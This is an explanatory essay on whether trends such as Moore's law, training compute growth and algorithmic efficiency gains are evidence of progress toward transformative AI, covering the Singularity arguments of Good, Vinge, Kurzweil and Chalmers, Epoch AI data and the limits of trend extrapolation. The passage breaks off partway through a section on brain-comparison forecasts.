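# Whether Trends Like Moore's Law Show Progress Toward Transformative AI

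## The Singularity argument and the curves used to support it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, usually given as two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the trend in 1965, and Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, first called it a law, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*. It describes what chip makers managed to do, and no law of physics guarantees that the trend will continue.

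Since the 1980s, writers on artificial intelligence have relied on this curve and others like it to argue that machines will match human beings, overtake them and remake the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, named AI with effects on that scale "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

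As the technology has changed, forecasters have also begun to plot the computing power used to train AI systems, the systems' error in predicting text, their test scores, and the length of the tasks they can finish. These are all indicators, which people measure because they expect them to move with something they cannot measure directly. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is an indicator of temperature, and well-tested physics connects the two. The connection between a transistor count or a test score and the transformation of the world is much less secure.

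### What Moore measured

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, wrote about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package across them, so each component gets cheaper. Past a certain point, though, too many chips come out faulty and the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50, judged that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected about 1,000 for 1970 and 65,000 for 1975. The evidence was thin, since the Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964.

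Growth followed the line for the ten years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then broke that growth down by cause. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become some 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, for a combined factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to the "cleverness" of designers, who had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and insulation. Chip size and line width could keep improving, but cleverness could add only perhaps another factor of four, so Moore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

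The quantity being measured also changed slightly. The 1965 article tracks the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component, while the 1975 paper plots the component counts of the most complex chips on sale. Neither measures how fast a computer runs, let alone what problems it can solve.

The change of slope has a large effect over time because small differences in doubling time compound. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) after t years. The table includes a doubling time of 18 months because others soon derived that figure for the speed of the fastest chips, as the critical book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts.

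| Doubling time | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | about 1.1 trillion-fold |
| 18 months | about 100-fold | about 107 million-fold |
| 2 years | 32-fold | about 1 million-fold |

Moore's revision therefore cut the ten-year forecast by a factor of 32 and would have cut a forty-year forecast by a factor of a million. Growth with a fixed doubling time is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Much of the line's appeal is that it is easy to extend, although by some definitions Moore's line has since bent.

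### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The Singularity argument began without a trend line. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

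This reasoning doesn't imply a date, but Good guessed at some. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to design a better machine would probably exist by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, and in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He also thought that building one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, which charts of components per chip don't measure.

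The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge brought the hardware curve into the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Hardware mattered to the first three. Vinge saw little point in expecting a human-equivalent machine until hardware matched the brain, and because the software would take many false starts, he thought the machine would probably arrive only once hardware was well past that mark. The curve therefore gives something like an earliest date, but it doesn't show how much longer the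 software will take.

Vinge also wrote that if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, the hardware curves would level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with very powerful computers but no Singularity.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution, biological or technological, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. He held that the rate of exponential growth also rises, because success attracts resources, and that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. His main evidence was a plot of the speed per thousand dollars of 49 famous calculators and computers. The plot covered five technologies, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed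 per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but thought this would hardly matter, because a sixth technology would take over.

This was a better measure than Moore's for the purpose. Speed per dollar captures improvements in the design of whole computers as well as chips, and it still applies when the technology changes. But Kurzweil wanted a conclusion about progress in general, and the data are much weaker evidence for that. The essay estimates that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, assuming the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives roughly this figure (ten years at double the rate, ten at quadruple, and so on, for a total of 20,460). If the rate grows smoothly, the same assumption gives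 about 14,800. This difference matters much less than the lack of any unit for measuring a year of progress.

In place of a unit, Kurzweil uses a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, that get closer together toward the present. *Machines of Loving Grace* attributes this pattern to people knowing the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so that their lists bunch up near their own time. Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease. He found the same acceleration in lists from fifteen other sources, which answers the charge of personal bias but not this objection, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same point in history.

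### Speed and intelligence

The most careful statement of the argument is *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each claim holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

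Good's reasoning supports the last step, and Chalmers identifies the assumption it depends on, which he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. But if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains continue forever but total only about 21%. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much each machine can improve its successor, not just on whether it can.

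Chalmers also distinguishes this intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines running on those processors take over the design. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so speed would pass every finite level within four years if physics allowed it. Moore's law alone doesn't produce this result, because a quantity with a fixed doubling time is finite on every date. The feedback produces this stronger, hyperbolic growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad finds that most advocates assume growth of this kind and that too little evidence supports it.

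An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. Vinge had already argued that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years might still produce no human insight.

The central step of the argument hardly depends on growing hardware. Chalmers thought that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware", so hardware trends were a poor guide to dates. The Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the intelligence explosion and its dangers, likewise suspected that AI was a software problem that would not "fall to Moore's Law". Faster hardware does support the word "soon" in the argument, because machines on faster processors would get through each round of design more quickly. It could also partly make up for diminishing returns, because modest gains in intelligence combined with large gains in speed would still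 have some of the effects of an explosion.

Chalmers has not always distinguished speed from intelligence. In an interview for *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it obvious that running human-level AI on ever-doubling hardware would make intelligence grow exponentially. Under the definitions in his 2010 paper, faster hardware alone would increase only speed.

### Three things "progress" can mean

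Chalmers reworks the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. His version requires only a capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. Whether a given capacity rises in this way is an open question. Chalmers finds it easier to believe of the ability to do science than of the ability to be happy. The same question applies to any forecast from a curve, and the answer depends on the target quantity the forecaster has in mind, of which three are common.

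Broad human-level ability is the oldest, and it corresponds to Chalmers's "AI". Many people now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such definitions have not ended disagreement over which systems qualify. At the start of 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, disputed the suggestion that an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, already met OpenAI's definition.

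The automation of AI research is narrower and closer to what Good described. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applies Good's loop to AI research. It argues that once AI does the research, the feedback from better software could outweigh diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably.

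Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is based on economic transformation. A more detailed version gives three ways to qualify. AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other world-changing technology. It could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive the transformation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judged that AI's effects on business, and even its potential to help authoritarian governments suppress dissent, fell far short of this definition.

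AI could reach one of these three targets without reaching the others. A system might speed up AI research while being useless at most jobs, and Karnofsky deliberately left room for transformative AI that lacks many human abilities. Machines with broad ability could also exist for years before firms reorganised around them. A curve that tracks progress toward one target well may therefore be poor evidence about the others.

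### How developers make and test a model

Chalmers's distinction between hardware and software has blurred since 2010, because current methods produce better systems when developers use more computation. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the network assigns a higher probability to whatever comes next in the text. The pretraining loss is the network's remaining error on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and the developer rewards good answers, which makes similar answers more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in these stages.

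According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from refinements after the initial training. An indicator that covers only the initial training or only the later refinements can miss gains from the other.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what the finished model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems with an automatic check on each answer. The score is the share of tasks the model gets right. Another measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* builds on a time-horizon curve from the evaluation organisation METR.

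### From a curve to a conclusion

In 2016 Karnofsky looked for trends from which to forecast transformative AI and found few he could use. Ten years later there are many. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) says that extending trend lines is the main method of AI forecasting and works well enough to count as state of the art. It also criticizes these lines for mostly tracking what is easy to measure, when people want to know how close AI is to doing AI research itself. Drawing a conclusion about that from a trend line requires five premises.

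1. The measured trend will continue. Moore's 1975 paper shows one way to examine this, which is to ask what has been driving the growth and how much each driver has left. Kurzweil's answer, that a new technology takes over when the old one runs out, is a generalisation from five cases.

2. The measured quantity moves with ability. More transistors, more computation or a lower prediction error must go together with machines that can do more. Chalmers's remark about software is an objection at exactly this point.

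3. The scale supports statements about rates and dates. Suppose a score doubles. It follows that ability has doubled only if the units of the score mean the same thing all the way up. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one.

4. Ability on tests carries over to real work. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, and much paid work has neither.

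5. That ability speeds up AI research itself. This is the proportionality thesis in modern dress. It requires AI that contributes to research, and contributions large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

Someone who assigns each premise an 80% probability and treats the premises as independent should assign the whole chain a probability of about 33%. Some forecasts need only part of the chain. AI could meet Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages without speeding up AI research, and runaway software progress requires AI's ability on tests to carry over to only one occupation.

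Even if one step in the argument fails, other reasons may still support the conclusion. Good's argument never relied on a curve, so the end of Moore's law could not refute it. Relying on a single indicator can also lead forecasters to underestimate progress as easily as overestimate it. A forecaster who tracked only transistor prices in 2010 could not have foreseen better algorithms.

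## Growth in chips, spending and algorithms

People use "Moore's law" loosely for growth in the density of transistors on a chip, the clock speed of processors, the computing power a dollar buys, and sometimes the total computation used to train an AI model. These trends have different causes, so one can slow while others continue. Until about 2005, density, clock speed and computing power per dollar rose together, so the loose usage did little harm. Since then their growth rates have diverged, and training compute has grown far faster than any of them.

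### Density, clock speed and price

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stalled first. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, they can also cut its voltage by k and run it k times faster. Power use is roughly proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed, and capacitance also falls by k, so each transistor uses 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip runs no hotter.

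Lowering the voltage as transistors shrank stopped working around 2005, because transistors leak too much current when the voltage gets very low. If the voltage stays fixed, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from about 100 MHz in 1994 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, a factor of 38. By 2024 they reached 6.2 GHz, a factor of 1.6 in twenty years. The chips that train AI run at only about 2 GHz and get their speed from performing thousands of operations at once.

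Transistor density is still rising, but slowly. The chip maker TSMC began volume production of its N2 process in late 2025 and advertises about 15% more transistors per unit of area than with N3E, a process two years older. At the pace of Moore's law, density would have doubled in those two years. Manufacturers make up some of the shortfall by using more silicon. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and its B200 from 2024 has 208 billion, but the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon that are each about as large as the H100. Doubling the area therefore accounts for a factor of 2 in the 2.6-fold increase, and denser packing accounts for a factor of 1.3.

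Computing power per dollar has held up better. *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated page from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, which amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. It can grow faster than transistor density partly because AI chips are specialised. They devote much of their area to multiplying large tables of numbers, and they use shorter, less precise numbers than most scientific computing needs.

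In Kurzweil's plot, speed per dollar was doubling every year by 2001, and the doubling time was still shrinking. Today's AI chips have a doubling time of 1.7 years, which does not support the idea that the growth rate keeps rising, though the comparison is rough because the machines and methods differ.

| Quantity | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 38-fold, 1994–2004 | 1.6-fold, 2004–2024 |
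| Transistor density | doubling about every 2 years | about 15% in 2 years (TSMC, N3E to N2) |
| Computing power per dollar | doubling every year (Kurzweil, for 2001) | doubling every 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Training compute, largest language models | | doubling every 5.2 months since 2020 |

Counting operations can also understate how much more useful the hardware has become. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold.

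### The effort behind the line

Moore's law lasted as long as it did partly because the industry kept spending more on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. When chip density doubles every two years, it grows about 35% a year. Sustaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this definition each researcher has become about 18 times less productive. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the yearly decline in productivity as 6.8%. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep chip density growing at the same pace.

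Each percentage increase in transistor counts takes more research effort than it once did. This matters to a forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic graph, because such a line assumes steady percentage growth. Calling the change a fall in "productivity" is open to objection, though, because a researcher today adds many more transistors than a researcher in 1971 did. Going from one billion transistors to two billion adds far more than going from one thousand to two thousand.

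The industry also planned around the law. American chip makers from the early 1990s, and an international group from 1998, published roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require, so that suppliers of materials and machines could have their products ready in time. A company that fell behind schedule expected its competitors to keep to it. On this view, Moore's law was a target that the industry coordinated on, which helps to explain why the trend was so steady. It also means that the industry could drop the target. Waldrop (2016) reported in *The Chips Are Down for Moore's Law* that the next roadmap would be the first not centred on the law.

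Both findings weaken Kurzweil's argument that a new technology reliably takes over when the old one reaches its limits. Growing amounts of money and labour kept this curve going, and the curve doesn't show how long people will keep supplying them.

### What makes training compute grow

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the length of the run in seconds, and the share of capacity used. A run with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of capacity. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, for a time the largest known run, used roughly 5 × 10^26. Our World in Data gives its highest estimate so far, about 9.4 × 10^26, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026.

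The growth rate of training compute depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. For the ten largest models at any time, it grew 5.3-fold a year, but growth slowed to about 4.2-fold around 2018. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, mainly because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. After they caught up around mid-2020, growth among the largest language models fell to about five-fold a year. Anyone who extended the 9.5-fold trend would have badly overestimated the compute of later models.

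Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 into three causes. Multiplying their yearly growth factors gives the total growth. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each cause can be assigned a share of the growth.

| Cause | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Product | 3.65-fold | |

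The product is less than the measured 4.17-fold growth because some models lack figures for at least one of the three causes. For models with figures for all three, the combined growth is 4.27-fold.

A faster chip may also cost more, so this table doesn't separate better engineering from higher spending. Training costs separate them better. Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows 5-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, so the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 5 / 3.5 = 1.43. This 43% annual gain is close to the 49% a year for chip prices, although the two figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 78% of the growth in training compute and better value for 22%. A separate Epoch AI analysis going back to 2010 also attributes most of the growth to spending.

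Training compute that grows 5-fold a year grows 3,125-fold in five years, which is roughly a 525-fold increase in spending multiplied by a 6-fold increase in computing per dollar. If chips stopped getting cheaper but budgets kept growing, training compute would still grow about 525-fold, so the end of Moore's law threatens the recent trend much less than many commentators assume, at least for the next few years. The trend is more vulnerable to a slowdown in spending, because it depends on budgets more than tripling every year. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving, training compute would grow only about 6-fold in five years, and a 3,125-fold increase would take about 23 years.

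### Where the growth could slow

Spending on computing can't grow faster than the economy forever. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's spending has been growing about 3-fold a year. After four more years of growth at Anthropic's rate, the company would be spending about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the United States now produces. Revenue from AI could pay for some of the increase, and AI that greatly enlarged the economy would raise the limit on spending, but then the forecast depends on the economic transformation that the spending trend is supposed to help predict.

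Chip supply is a nearer limit. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at about the same rate.

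A developer's computing can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If a group with half the supply expanded its computing 5-fold a year while the total grew 3.3-fold, it would have the entire supply in about 20 months. After that, the group's computing could grow only as fast as the total, although each developer could still put more of its own chips into a single run.

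The useful length of a training run is limited because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that starts L years before release achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses growth of 1.35-fold a year for hardware and 3-fold for methods, which gives g = ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40 and an ideal length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

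Some slowing may already have happened. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of the largest pretraining runs, which it attributes to the time even the richest companies needed to build data centres and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the trend. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so the estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies growth of about 3.6-fold a year between them. Growth of 5-fold a year from GPT-3 would have led to a training run eight times larger than Astra's. That gap is too big to ignore, although GPT-3 was exceptionally large for its date, which lowers the calculated growth rate, and larger runs may have gone unreported.

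There are also reasons to expect growth to continue for some years. Building a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years, so companies have already committed to much of the capacity they will use in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects the main trends in computing and cost to last through 2030.

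### How well such trends forecast themselves

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested rules for forecasting costs on historical cost and production data for 62 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data up to a past date, then compared them with what followed. One rule was a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, proposed in 1936 by the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind.

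Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. Wright's law is cost = a × Q^(−b), where Q is cumulative production. If Q grows as e^(gt), cost falls as e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law. Their predictions differ when production growth changes. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%. If it doubles every year, cost falls 20% a year, but if it doubles every five years, cost falls only about 4% a year. So if investment in AI levelled off, Wright's law would predict slower improvement in chips too, and growth would slow by more than the earlier multiplication implies.

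Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how the errors grow. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift: it falls by an average amount each year, plus a random shock that later years don't undo. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster has m years of data, the variance of the error τ years ahead is approximately

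σ² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second arises because the forecaster has to estimate the drift from limited data, and the effect of an error in that estimate grows with the length of the forecast. With six years of data, the typical error is about 1.1σ after one year, 3.5σ after six and 6σ after twelve. If σ were 0.3, the forecasts would be off by factors of about 1.4, 2.8 and 6. Farmer and Lafond found that real shocks are correlated from year to year, which makes the errors larger. Their formula fitted the record of 53 technologies well.

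The trend in training compute has a short track record. Epoch AI checked whether extrapolating from GPT-3 would have predicted the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, which was released in December 2023 and used an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations. Growth of 4-fold a year gives 4 × 10^25 and growth of 5-fold gives 8 × 10^25, both within a factor of two of the estimate. But a forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between the 3.2-fold rate for notable models and the 6.9-fold rate for the largest ones. Those rates give about 2 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26, a more than tenfold difference after three and a half years.

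Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, judge that trends in computing have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware and from investors' large bets. They also find that nobody has independently validated the influential forecasting models built on those trends. Historical tests support forecasts of computing a few years ahead, with wide error bars. The tests can't account for a change in the underlying growth rate, such as the sharp slowdown in clock speed growth after decades of steady increases.

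### Whether software improves too

Critics of the Singularity argument have long held that software doesn't improve the way hardware does. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth (1995) repeated the observation in *A Plea for Lean Software* that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. Jaron Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, used a similar complaint to argue against predictions of runaway machine intelligence in *One Half of a Manifesto*. He described a kind of Moore's law in reverse, in which programs grow more bloated as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper.

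Measurements show large gains from better algorithms on well-defined problems. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied areas including chess, the factoring of large numbers and machine learning, and found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019, networks needed 44 times less computation to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Over the same period, Moore's law would have cut the cost of computation by a factor of 11.

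*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for language, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of prediction error halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year (1.8 to 5.3). Progress can be faster in individual cases. Epoch AI noted in its review of 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its v3 model with about a tenth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3.

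Wirth and Lanier may still have been right about the programs they had in mind. A word processor has no fixed score to reach with less computation, and its makers add features until it feels as slow as the last version. Researchers measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much less computation is needed to reach a known level of performance. Chalmers's point about software concerned discovering methods that reach a new level. The measurements bear on that only indirectly, on the assumption that savings at the old level also help at the next.

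### Effective compute

That assumption is built into the idea of effective compute, which combines hardware and software in one number:

E(t) = C(t) × A(t).

Here C(t) is the training compute of a model in year t. A(t) is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in the base year, divided by the compute needed in year t. With 2023 as the base year, if reaching that level took 10^24 operations in 2023 and takes 10^23 in 2025, then A(2025) is 10, and a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2025 has an effective compute of 10^26 in 2023 terms.

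With compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithms improving 3-fold, effective compute grows 125 × 27 = 3,375-fold in three years. But Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress is 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which puts the three-year total anywhere from 125 × 8 = 1,000 to 125 × 216 = 27,000. Algorithmic progress is by far the less certain factor, and forecasts that use effective compute are subject to all of this uncertainty.

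The formula also makes A depend only on the year, so a new method must save the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing important innovations from small modern models and measuring how much efficiency they lost. These innovations explained less than a factor of 10. Others in the published literature added less than another factor of 10, for a total below 100. The estimates by Ho and colleagues imply a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

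Experiments at several scales accounted for most of the gap. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, beats the older LSTM design by a margin that widens as compute increases. For example, if a design's advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute, and it needs half as much compute as its rival in a run of 10^19 operations, it would need a sixteenth as much at 10^25. By extrapolating to the largest models, Gundlach and colleagues could explain gains of about 6,930-fold, mostly from the switch to the transformer.

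Much of what the formula assigns to A therefore became available only because C was growing. Slower growth in computing would then slow measured algorithmic progress too, and a forecast that treats the two as independent would be too confident. Algorithmic progress has therefore also been much slower for small models than the headline rate implies, which matters for plans to improve AI through many small experiments. But developers working at the largest scale get nearly the full gain, and forecasts of the most capable systems mostly concern those developers. These results are extrapolated from modest experiments, so the exact split could change. Still, the evidence that some gains depend on scale is strong enough that a single value of A for each year is at best an approximation.

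### The falling price of a fixed score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of running AI models to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. This is six times faster than the fall in the price of computing and four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing. In one steep case, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

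The cost of reaching a given score falls at 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. The slower rate is close to what better chips and algorithms would produce together, at 1.49 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year. This match may be partly a coincidence, since the 3-fold figure is an estimate for training models rather than running them. But it fits the idea that much of the early drop comes from changes in pricing more than in technology.

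Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes this to competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. It also cites earlier work with rates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. All of these estimates show rapid decline, but forecasters shouldn't give much weight to any single rate. Falling prices make existing AI abilities available to more people and for more tasks, which matters for economic transformation, but they don't show when a model will reach a higher score.

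### The missing figures

These claims have become hard to test on the newest models because the companies that build them rarely publish their training compute. Outsiders estimate it from details of the hardware and its use, among other methods, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no training compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

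Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 for a sample of 62 systems chosen for the purpose. All 35 systems with openly available weights had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. METR had measured time horizons for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, which is very little evidence for a claim about how time horizons rise with compute. The gaps are also not random, since they depend on which company built the model and when.

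Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, explains that gaps in the compute figures make it hard to tell whether progress comes mainly from more computation or from better methods. The time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power lines limits the speed of progress if it depends mainly on computation, but matters much less if it depends mainly on methods. Even where researchers have estimated the compute, the estimate can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, or about two years of growth at 5-fold a year.

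## Forecasts that compare computers with brains

The oldest way to forecast machine intelligence from hardware trends is to compare computers with the human brain. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second the brain performs, works out when an affordable computer will perform as many, and expects human-level intelligence around that date or some time after. Estimating the brain's computing power is much harder than extending the trend in computer prices, because nobody knows how much of what neurons do matters for thinking.

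### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec was a roboticist, and he chose the retina because biologists know roughly what it does and programmers had written robot-vision software that does a similar job. The retina checks about a million small patches of the image for edges and motion, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so a computer that matched the retina would have to run at

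10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. Multiplying by that factor gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

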